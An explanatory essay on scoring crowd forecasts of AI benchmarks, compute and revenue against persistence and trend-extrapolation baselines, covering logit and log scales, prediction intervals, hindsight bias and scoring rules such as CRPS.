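# Do crowd forecasts of AI progress beat simple trend extrapolation?

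## What is being compared, and why compare it with a simple rule?

Websites, prize contests and survey panels publish predictions of how fast AI will advance, and most of them combine many people's answers into a single number, the crowd forecast. In March 2026, for example, traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* predicted a top score of about 172 for the year on the index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from 37 AI tests. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave 169.5, since the record was 154 in January and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, according to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence.

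That comparison is a reconstruction that neither Manifold nor Cotra published. Manifold, where people bet with play money, shows a probability for each five-point band of scores. The figure of 172 comes from interpolating within the band that contains the median.

The two numbers are close, but the crowd's number takes the attention of many people, while drawing a line with a ruler takes a minute. To test whether the extra effort improves accuracy, we can score the crowd against a naive baseline, a forecast that a fixed simple rule produces from past values alone. The two most common rules are the persistence baseline, which keeps the quantity at its latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues its past rate of growth.

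### How a numeric question works

A usable question specifies a quantity, a date and a source that will settle the answer. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The answer will be the highest score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day. The question also gives forecasters a starting point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38.3% as of 2 February 2026.

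Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, words its questions precisely so that everyone can agree, before and after the event, on which outcomes count. Small differences in wording can change the quantity being forecast. On the Humanity's Last Exam question, a score that a laboratory announces counts only once the Center lists it. By contrast, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* resolves to the highest reported accuracy on the hardest part of a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. If Epoch AI releases a new version of comparable difficulty while the question is open, the question switches to that version.

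Forecasters answer with a probability distribution. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016), the post that introduced numeric questions there, describes a fixed amount of probability that each person spreads over a range, more narrowly the surer they are. Metaculus forecasters can now add together up to four bell curves, which is useful for a belief like "probably a small gain, possibly a big jump". Good Judgment Open and Manifold divide the range into bands instead. A day after the Humanity's Last Exam question opened, the crowd gave a 34% chance to a score between 50 and 55, 45% to 55 to 65, and 21% to 65 to 75. Interpolation puts the median near 59.

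The median is the natural number to compare with a simple trend extrapolation, though it leaves out how unsure the crowd was. In early 2025, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median of 65.7%. In their combined distribution, the chance of a result between 52% and 78.5% was only 50%.

### Who is in the crowd

People on an open platform forecast mostly for reputation and can revise their forecasts at any time. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast stands until its owner changes it and is scored for all the time it stands, which rewards forecasting early and keeping up with the news. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to score better by stating something other than what they believe. The site publishes a time-weighted median of all the forecasts.

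That median can change a lot. On the FrontierMath question, it had fallen from 65.7% to 42.4% by the last estimate Metaculus showed, which was based on 22 forecasters. Anyone scoring "the Metaculus forecast" against a trend line therefore has to pick a day and fit the line using only the data available that day. Prediction markets have the same problem, because prices can change at any time as traders profit by correcting ones that look wrong. Manifold's implied median for FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 64% on 23 February 2026 to about 68% on 9 May, when its prices implied a 30% chance of a score in the sixties and a 27% chance of one in the seventies.

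In 2021 a machine-learning research group commissioned a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The prize money was small, at $5,000 per benchmark across all four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to roughly $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also capped the width of some distributions, so very unsure forecasters could not always express their full uncertainty.

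Tournaments bundle many questions and often award prize money by rank. One round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress had about 30 questions on benchmarks and other indicators, all looking 24 months ahead, with prizes for the top five forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that prizes of this kind discourage people from sharing information and encourage them to distort their probabilities. When only the top places win money, a bold forecast has a better chance of winning than a sensible one close to everyone else's. It is unclear how much this distorts the crowd median, since exaggerations in opposite directions partly cancel out. Metaculus changed its tournament formula in March 2024. Each forecaster's share of the prize money now depends on the square of their total score relative to the other participants, and Metaculus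 considers the new method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. It also hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions, so that people cannot simply copy it.

Surveys are different again, because people usually answer once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Its 421 participants came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. The reward was a place on a leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes how the forecasts are combined, which is by taking each person's median and then the median of those.

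OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering the 2025 survey. By the AI Futures Project's count, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The record on FrontierMath was 2% when the first group answered and 24% when the second group did. A median for the whole survey mixes the two groups, and no single starting value for a baseline is fair to both.

The organizers of an expert panel choose who takes part. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) and the general public. The panel answers in dated waves, and the institute sometimes repeats a question. It asked about AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*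 (2026) reports. Published answers aren't updated between waves, so it is easy to tell when a panel made a forecast, but the forecast goes stale quickly.

### What the questions measure

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100, so extending a straight line can predict an impossible score. If the best system's score on a test rose from 30% to 70% in one year, the line would reach 110% the next. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, uses a different scale, on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. A system can score above 1, but Epoch AI estimates that the ceiling is about 1.82 on average, and some participants in the 2025 survey forecast scores above that.

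Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has no such ceiling, and neither does revenue. Both tend to grow by multiples, so forecasters think in terms of "three times last year". The corresponding simple rule is log-linear extrapolation, which extends a straight line through the logarithms of past values. Definitions cause problems here too. Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted the annualised revenue of three AI companies, meaning December's revenue times twelve, which for a fast-growing company is far more than its actual revenue for the year.

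A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The testing organisation METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. In January 2026 the longest at 50% reliability was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, as Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter, so readers can infer little about one from a forecast of the other. Estimates of the longest horizons are also poor, because METR has few long tasks. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, it may be impossible to tell whether a crowd or a trend line came closer.

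### Why accuracy alone says little

In the 1880s Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States. He claimed to be right 96.6% of the time. In 1884 a critic named Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

A forecaster can lose to a naive rule on one measure and still have real information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, found more skill in Finley's 2,803 forecasts than Gilbert's remark suggests. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases and Finley had forecast 28 of them, while the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two. The share of correct forecasts was a bad measure of this skill because nearly all of that share came from quiet days that anyone could have forecast correctly.

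Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill, since a forecast can be accurate just because the weather was easy to predict. The reference guide *Forecast verification* defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and outcome, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as chance or persistence (predicting no change). Similarly, a crowd that predicts an AI benchmark score to within two points has done well if the score jumped by forty points, but has shown little skill if the score barely moved, because predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

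How much a win means depends on the reference forecast. The tornado-warning study *Compared to What* compares warnings with what would be expected from the conditions around each storm, which is a far more demanding standard than chance. Metaculus's Baseline score uses a less demanding standard, a flat distribution that treats every value in the range as equally likely. If the record on a benchmark is already 70% and the range runs from 0 to 100%, the flat distribution puts 70% of its probability on scores below the record, which can no longer be the answer. A positive Baseline score therefore shows that a forecaster knows something about the question, but not whether the forecast is better than extrapolating the trend.

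### Why "nothing changes" is a weak rival

The forecasting textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that persistence, or forecasting no change, is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose next step is as likely to go down as up. Many prices behave roughly like that.

Most of the AI quantities above are frontier records, meaning the best value that any system has reached so far. A new model can raise the record or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. The persistence baseline predicts that the record will stay where it is, so it can only be right or too low.

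A little algebra shows how easy this makes life for the crowd. Let *R* be the record on the day of the forecast, *m* the crowd's median and *R′* the record when the question closes. If *m* is above *R*, the crowd is closer to the outcome than persistence whenever

*R′* > (*R* + *m*) / 2,

which means whenever the record makes more than half the gain that the crowd expected. Take the capabilities index again, with January's 154 as the starting point for everyone (generous to the crowd's rivals or not, depending on what had happened by March). The crowd at 172 beats persistence if the index ends the year above 163. To beat the trend line at 169.5 it needs the index to end above roughly 171. If the index finished at 166, the crowd would be off by 6 points, persistence by 12 and the line by 3.5. The crowd would have a comfortable win over one baseline and a clear loss to the other, with the same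 forecast.

Persistence is still a fair baseline in some cases. It is hard to beat over a few weeks, when a record often doesn't change, and on benchmarks that are close to their ceiling or that developers have stopped reporting. A record can also fall without any real decline if its keeper changes the method, and Manifold's rules for the capabilities index allow for rescaled scores. Other AI quantities can actually decline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the valuation per employee of top AI companies would be $13 million or less in 2026, compared with $14.2 million in late 2025. The share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem can also drop.

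For frontier records over a year or more, the trend line is a stronger benchmark than persistence, and forecasters already use it. Many participants in the 2025 survey explained their revenue forecasts by citing growth of two to three times a year, and some wrote only that they were extrapolating previous trends. Cotra started from the long-run trend when she forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because growth might recently have sped up. Scoring her forecast against persistence would mostly reward her for knowing the trend. Scoring it against the trend line tests whether the four or five hours she added made it more accurate.

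## How do you build and score a fair baseline?

Extending Cotra's trend to the end of a year takes one multiplication, but extrapolating trends for a whole set of questions and comparing the results with a crowd's forecasts involves half a dozen choices, some of which can reverse the result. The comparison is fair if the extrapolation rule uses only information available to forecasters when they answered, and if both forecasts are for the same question, in the same form, and made on the same date.

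### Freezing the data

The first step is to limit the baseline to data that was public on the date of the crowd's forecast. The date matters most when a benchmark record has just jumped, as the FrontierMath record did when OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey of forecasts for 2025.

A baseline should include only scores that were public when it was frozen. An evaluator may test a model weeks after its release and still plot the score at the release date, so a chart downloaded today can show scores at dates before they were public. A score published in March for a model released in January doesn't belong in a baseline frozen in February. Evaluators also correct old scores, so an archived copy of the data is safer than the current one.

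It is easier to give both sides the same information when the comparison is planned in advance. To do this, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asks people and language models the same questions with the same due date. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes a similar rule for contests between paid forecasters and AI bots, under which the site counts only the forecasts standing when it reveals the crowd's prediction.

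For a question that stays open for months, the alternative is to recompute the baseline every day from that day's data, then average the crowd's and the baseline's scores over the whole period. In an online comment on an analysis of Metaculus' AI questions, Muehlbacher preferred averaging over time to scoring at the close, since many of those questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known.

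### Choosing the series

The baseline should forecast the quantity used to resolve the question. If the question is about the best score by any system, the baseline should extrapolate the series of record scores. A line fitted to all models describes the typical model, which can improve at quite a different rate, for example in a year when developers release many small, cheap systems.

Records also need sampling at fixed intervals. A list of record-breaking models contains only gains, and you can't estimate how long the next record will take from the average gain per record. Noting the current record on the same day each year or quarter keeps periods without a new record in the data.

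It is better to build the baseline from one evaluator's scores than from several, and the best choice is the evaluator whose scores will resolve the question. Evaluators often get different scores for the same model because they allow it different tools or a different number of attempts. If one evaluator measures 50% for a model in January and another measures 58% for the same model in June, a series that switches from the first to the second will show an eight-point gain even though the model hasn't improved.

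When that evaluator has too little history to estimate a growth rate, a reasonable compromise is to take the rate from a longer series elsewhere and the starting value from the resolution source. On the Humanity's Last Exam question, the baseline would start from the score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, even if a laboratory had already announced a higher one. It would still tend to be a little high, because the Center takes time to list new models.

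### Choosing the scale

Compute and revenue grow by multiples, so the baseline is a straight line through their logarithms. If a company's revenue grows from $2 billion to $6 billion in a year, a line through the raw figures predicts $10 billion for the next year, while a line through the logarithms predicts $18 billion. The examples below use base-10 logarithms, where an increase of 1 is a factor of ten and an increase of about 0.3 is a doubling.

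A trend baseline for benchmark scores should use the logit scale, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the share of questions answered correctly. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If a score rises from 40% to 60% in a year, the odds grow from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. Another year at that rate gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or a score of 77%, and the year after that gives 88%.

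| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the scores | 60% | 80% | 100% | 120% |
| Straight line through the logits | 60% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Logits with a 90% ceiling | 60% | 75% | 83% | 87% |

The logit line assumes that a system could eventually get everything right. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system would score only about 90%. The last row of the table shows the effect of replacing 1−*p* with 0.9−*p*. A lower ceiling is legitimate only if someone had estimated it by the freeze date, because a ceiling chosen after scores have levelled off uses part of the outcome the baseline is supposed to predict.

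Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no logit. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers, which turns 0 out of 50 into about 1%.

### Drawing the line

Most of the rest of the method comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which studies how the costs of technologies fall over time. It models the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's log cost is the previous year's plus a constant average change (the drift) and a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest log cost and adds the mean past change for each year ahead.

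Adding up the changes cancels every value between the first and last in the window, so the mean change depends only on those two. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* describes the drift rule as a line drawn between the first and last observations and continued into the future. Moving the start date by one year can therefore change the forecast a lot.

The history of computer chips shows how much the window can matter. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts that the number of components per chip doubled every year at first, later every 18 months, and then every two years. Ten years of growth at the first rate multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, and at the last rate by 32.

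A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but an average of only a few yearly changes is noisy. When Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank as the window grew. This supports using all the available data, at least for technology costs. Few AI benchmarks have close to 16 years of history, so in practice the advice is to shorten the window only for a reason that applied before the forecast.

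On short series, fitting a curve instead of a line usually isn't worth it, even if progress seems to be speeding up. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) notes that fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse.

The forecaster also has to choose where the line begins. An ordinary regression line through the logarithms needn't pass through the latest value, and using it assumes that a series that has strayed from its trend will return to it. The random walk starts from the latest value and treats every shock as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. It also suits a frontier record better, because such a record cannot fall and a regression line can start below it.

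### Turning the line into a distribution

A crowd usually gives a distribution, and the baseline needs one too. Let *y* be the logarithm of the latest value, *μ* the mean past change per year, *s* the standard deviation of those changes, *m* the number of past changes (no longer the crowd's median) and *h* the number of years ahead. Then

median = *y* + *hμ*

variance = *s*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The variance has two parts. The first comes from future shocks, whose combined variance after *h* years is *hs*². The second comes from estimating the drift from *m* changes, which gives the estimate a variance of *s*²/*m*. Any error in the estimate repeats every year, so after *h* years it adds *h*²*s*²/*m*. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data (*h* = *m*). Farmer and Lafond derive both formulas in different notation, and Lafond and colleagues use the same variance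 in their follow-up.

In an invented example, the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic steps). Over six past changes, the record has grown fivefold a year, with a yearly volatility of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. The question closes in 1.5 years. The logarithm of the record is about 26.7 and the logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so the median is 26.7 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 27.75, or about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The variance is 0.3² × (1.5 + 1.5²/6), or about 0.17, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the median, so the 80% interval runs from about 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

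Measuring the record every quarter would not change this answer. There would be four times as many changes and four times as many steps ahead, each with a quarter of the variance, so the formula would again give 0.17 as long as the changes are independent. Quarterly data help to estimate the volatility more precisely, but not the drift.

The same formula works on the logit scale. If a score had reached 60% after four changes at the pace of the earlier example, with a volatility of 0.4 logits, the forecast for the next year would be 77%, with an 80% interval from 66% to 86%. The interval extends further below the forecast than above it because the score is nearing the ceiling.

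The interval in the compute example is too narrow, for two reasons that Farmer and Lafond work out. One is that the volatility is estimated from only six numbers. Accounting for this means replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t* with *m*−1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The interval then widens to between 1.4 × 10²⁷ and 2.3 × 10²⁸.

The second reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than the formula assumes. Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. They correct for this using the same strength of correlation for all technologies, because no single series was long enough to give a reliable estimate of its own. With their preferred value, the interval in the example becomes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 2.7 × 10²⁸.

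They tested all this by hindcasting. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they fitted the rule using only the five changes before it, then forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. After they divided each error by the spread that the corrected formula predicts, the errors for all technologies and horizons followed nearly the same *t* distribution.

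Farmer and Lafond's design involves some hindsight. They used the full series to decide which technologies were improving, so they dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose, though a forecaster at the time might well have included it. They report that their basic results barely depend on which series they include. Selection is a more serious concern for AI, because people tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks on which they already expect progress.

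With enough data, one can skip the formula, apply the rule at every earlier date, and set the interval from the spread of its errors at the same horizon. Intervals based on how closely the line fits the past are too narrow because, as Chatfield (1998) explains in *Prediction Intervals*, forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests. Free Range Statistics' *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time.

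Frontier records need one more adjustment, because the bell curve puts some probability on impossible values below the current record. In the compute example this is only about half a percent, which can be moved to "no change". For the persistence baseline it would be half, because the textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* gives that rule a spread of *s*√*h* around the latest value. It is more sensible to treat persistence as a single number and compare it with the crowd's median.

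### How hindsight gets in

Suppose the six yearly growth factors behind the compute example were 2.5, 16, 8, 3.2, 5 and 3.2, the crowd's median was 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the actual record was 4.5 × 10²⁷. The crowd's error is then 0.16 in base-10 logarithms. Here are six rules someone could apply once the record is known.

| Rule | Forecast (FLOP) | Error | Who was closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six changes | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 0.10 | Baseline |
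| Mean of the last three changes | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.10 | Baseline |
| Start the series one year later | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.19 | Crowd |
| Leave out the sixteenfold year as an outlier | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 0.05 | Baseline |
| Regression line through the logarithms | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 0.36 | Crowd |
| Last year's gain in FLOP, repeated | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 0.65 | Crowd |

The forecasts differ by a factor of ten, and the crowd beats three of the six. The regression line does so badly here because growth had been slowing, which leaves the end of the line, where the forecast starts, well above the actual record. An analyst who sees that the first rule did badly may decide, with no intent to cheat, that one year looks like an outlier.

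The best way to keep the comparison fair is to fix the rules before the outcome is known. Metaculus recommends that platforms commit to a scoring method before they collect any data, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a method that supports the answer they prefer. Organisers can also enter the baseline in the competition. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative, for example, compares the entries in its forecasting challenge with a null model.

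If you aren't sure which rule to fix, you can use past data to choose. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well six simple rules would have predicted past progress in 62 technologies. For AI, you would test the candidate rules on older benchmarks, using data up to the freeze date, and keep the one with the smallest errors.

None of this is possible for forecasts that resolved before anyone set a baseline. The analyst already knows the outcome, so the honest course is to report every rule that a sensible person could have defended on the freeze date. The last rule in the table fails that test regardless of the outcome, because compute had been growing by multiples for years. The baseline wins under three of the other five rules and the crowd wins under two, so the comparison depends on the rule. The result would be much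 stronger evidence for the crowd if it had won under all five.

The choice of questions needs the same discipline, because the forecasts that people still talk about are mostly misses.

### Young, revised and replaced benchmarks

A single benchmark score isn't enough to estimate a growth rate. One can use persistence, leave the question out, or borrow the average yearly change in logits from similar benchmarks that were further along by the freeze date. Borrowing is reasonable, but it adds another choice to the list above.

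A rate estimated from only two scores is often very unreliable. For example, if the record on a test of 50 hard problems went from one solved problem to three in a year, the logit line would give 17% for the next year and 38% for the year after. If the first system had happened to solve two problems instead of one, the line would give 9% and 13%, so one lucky answer would cut the two-year forecast by about two-thirds.

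The width of the distribution is even harder to estimate, because volatility can't be calculated from a single change. With two changes and the same volatility as in the compute example, the *t* distribution puts the ends of the 80% interval a factor of 31 above and below the median, compared with a factor of 4 for six changes. A baseline that wide is easy to beat on any score that rewards precision. Borrowing volatility from other series helps if they improve at a similar pace. The pace matters because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic.

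Test sets also change. If a benchmark's owner removes faulty questions, the record score can jump without any new model, and the jump would look like progress on a trend line fitted across the change. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with televisions, which improved so much that prices from different years were not for the same product. The clean solution is to use only systems that the evaluator has scored on the new set.

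If the question set changes after the baseline forecast is made, as Manifold's rules for FrontierMath Tier 4 allow, the analyst has to keep the original forecast and convert it to the new set's scale. Suppose systems that scored 40% on the old set score 46% on the new one. Their odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.28, and multiplying the odds by the same factor turns a forecast of 70% on the old set into 75% on the new one. The analyst can use later scores for this conversion because they only change the forecast's scale and don't make it more accurate. The crowd's forecast needs the same conversion, unless forecasters already knew the switch was coming.

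### Three ways to score a forecast

The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast median and the outcome. It should be calculated on the transformed scale. On the raw scale, missing a record of 10²⁸ FLOP by a factor of two adds a hundred times as much error as missing a record of 10²⁶ by the same factor, so the largest quantity in the set dominates the total score. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* makes this case for disease forecasts and recommends transforming both forecasts and outcomes before scoring them.

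The log score uses the whole distribution. It is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Many statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better. Suppose the crowd in the compute example had a normal distribution around its median of 6.5 × 10²⁷ with a standard deviation of 0.25. At the outcome of 4.5 × 10²⁷, its density was 1.30 and the baseline's was 0.95, using the first formula's spread of 0.41. The log scores are 0.26 for the crowd and −0.06 for the baseline.

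A density can exceed 1, so a log score for a numeric question can be positive and in theory has no upper limit. Metaculus caps it by restricting how sharply forecasters can concentrate their distributions. The meaningful quantity is the difference between two forecasts' scores, here 0.32, which means the crowd gave the outcome 38% more density. That difference is the same on the logarithmic and the raw scale, because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

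CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, measures how far the whole distribution was from the outcome. For every value *x*, take the forecast probability *F*(*x*) that the result will be *x* or less. With hindsight, the right probability was 0 for values below the outcome *Y* and 1 for values from *Y* upwards. Square the gap at each point and add up the squares:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*Y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

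where **1**{*Y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if *Y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The result is in the units of the quantity itself, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the absolute error, as the statistician Gneiting points out. In the example the crowd gets 0.098 and the baseline 0.105.

The crowd does worse on absolute error, 0.160 to 0.096, but better on both of the other scores. Its median was further off, but its range was narrower and the outcome still fell well inside it. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that two proper scoring rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score is one of the things to fix beforehand.

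The log score depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so probability placed just next to it does not improve the score. A single very overconfident forecast can also ruin an average. CRPS gives credit for near misses, which Metaculus lists among the benefits of scores of this type. For a record that several evaluators measure slightly differently, CRPS on the transformed scale seems the better main score, with the log score as a check for overconfidence.

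If the crowd's forecast is a probability distribution, the baseline should be one too. Suppose the baseline is a single number equal to the crowd's median, and the crowd's forecast is a normal distribution of exactly the right width. The crowd's CRPS will be 29% lower on average, only because CRPS treats a single number as a claim of certainty. An analyst could report that difference as skill, although the crowd had no information about the trend that wasn't already in the baseline.

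### Skill scores and paired comparisons

The skill score puts the two errors into one figure:

skill = 1 − (crowd error / baseline error)

If the crowd's average error is 0.12 and the baseline's is 0.15, the skill is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the crowd's error is 20% smaller. Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the baseline did better. In the compute example, the skill is −0.67 by absolute error and 0.07 by CRPS. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which ranks AI forecasters, uses "skill score" differently. Its zero point is the score of the language model GPT-4o, so a positive value there doesn't imply that a forecaster beat any naive rule.

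Errors should be averaged across questions before dividing the crowd's by the baseline's. Suppose the crowd's errors on two questions are 0.1 and 0.2, and the baseline's are 0.05 and 0.5. Calculating skill separately for each question gives −1 and 0.6, and their mean of −0.2 makes the crowd look worse than the baseline. But the crowd's average error is 0.15 and the baseline's is 0.275, which gives a skill of 0.45. The first method misleads because dividing by the baseline's small error on the first question produces a large ratio.

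Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, prefers to report the difference between the two scores instead of the ratio. The difference is the only option for the log score of a numeric forecast, because a perfect score would be infinite and no forecast could cover a measurable share of the distance to it. Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio misleads in small samples. With ten questions and two equally good forecasters, the expected skill of one relative to the other is −0.25 when the measure is squared error and their errors are normal and independent. Reporting the difference alongside the skill score avoids most of these problems.

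Both sides must also be scored on the same questions, because questions vary so much in difficulty. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 expert forecasts and found that differences between questions outweighed differences between experts. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, defines a skill score as a comparison of two forecasts scored against the same data.

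In an extreme case from 2024, a Metaculus bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in direct comparison with professional forecasters. The bot had lost 383 points on a question the professionals had not forecast, by giving a song a 1% chance of winning an award that it went on to win. A paired comparison averages the difference in scores on each shared question at the same date. The analyst needs a rule in advance for questions the baseline can't forecast, such as leaving them out for both sides. When an AI system skips a question, Karger and colleagues fill the gap with a 50% forecast or the current crowd forecast, depending on the type of question.

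Averaging the differences in score is better than counting wins. Muehlbacher gives the example of two forecasters predicting the total of two dice. One knows the exact probability of each total, and the other treats all eleven totals as equally likely. The first gets the better log score only two times out of three, because the second gives more probability to the rare totals. A crowd that wins 60% of its comparisons with a trend line could therefore be anything from slightly to vastly better.

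Erratic series produce large errors for every forecaster, and these errors dominate an average score, which can lead to unintuitive rankings (Real World Data Science, 2023). Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the past volatility of its series, and this works for crowd forecasts too. A single strong model can also raise the record on many benchmarks at once, so results across benchmarks are not independent. Metaculus gives linked questions less weight, counting a group of three logically related ones as 1.5 questions in total.

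### When only medians are public

Many surveys and platforms publish little more than the crowd's median. That rules out the log score and CRPS, leaving the absolute error on the transformed scale, which doesn't measure whether the crowd was as unsure as it should have been. In the compute example, the crowd with a standard deviation of 0.25 had a log score of 0.26. A crowd with the same median but a standard deviation of 0.05 would have had the same absolute error but a log score of −3.0, because it would have been nearly certain of a figure that was 44% too high.

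Organisers often also publish the range of the participants' medians. This range measures only how much the participants disagree, though it is easily mistaken for the crowd's uncertainty. If a hundred people all give a median of about 60% but each is very unsure, the range will still be narrow.

Even a point forecast can be ambiguous. Forecasters without clear instructions may report different features of their distribution, according to lecture slides from CUSO, a group of Swiss universities. The difference can be large for a quantity that grows by multiples. In the compute example, the baseline's median is 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but its mean is about 8.8 × 10²⁷ because the long upper tail pulls it up. If a survey asks for an "expected value", some forecasters may give the median and others the mean, so a crowd that agrees exactly with the trend line could appear to predict over 50% more compute.

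## What have tournaments found when crowds were scored against a baseline?

Analysts have published baseline comparisons for two large sets of AI forecasts, using very different baselines. They compared Metaculus forecasts with a flat distribution over each question's range. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk with a no-change rule and a trend rule. The tournament therefore comes closer to testing whether crowds beat extrapolation, although many of its questions were not about AI.

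### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. The 111 questions covered the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks, hardware measures such as the computing power per dollar of the best graphics chip, the number of papers researchers would post in a given field, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years.

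By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the crowd forecast for each one as it stood when the question closed, using a log score that gives a flat distribution zero. The crowd's mean score was 0.701, and about 70% of its forecasts scored above zero. If the logarithms are natural, that mean implies that the crowd typically gave the actual outcome about twice the density that a flat distribution did.

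The mean for all numeric questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or nearly nine times the flat density. Prieto concluded that the crowd only narrowly beat chance in the tournament and did worse than usual despite the prize money, perhaps because the questions were harder or attracted less effort. Prieto also warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

Another possible reason is the width of the ranges. Whoever writes a numeric question chooses its range, and a wider range makes the flat distribution easier to beat. If the range becomes ten times wider and the crowd's forecast stays the same, the flat density falls to a tenth and the crowd's log score rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, though the crowd knows nothing more. Range width would account for the whole gap between 2.17 and 0.701 if the typical Metaculus question had a range about four times as wide, relative to the crowd's uncertainty,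 as the typical tournament question.

Muehlbacher, who worked at Metaculus, disagreed with the "narrowly beats chance" reading. In his dice example, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds beat a flat distribution only 67% of the time, so a crowd that beats it on 70% of questions may be forecasting about as well as anyone could. He preferred scores averaged over time, and expected them to give different numbers but a similar overall picture.

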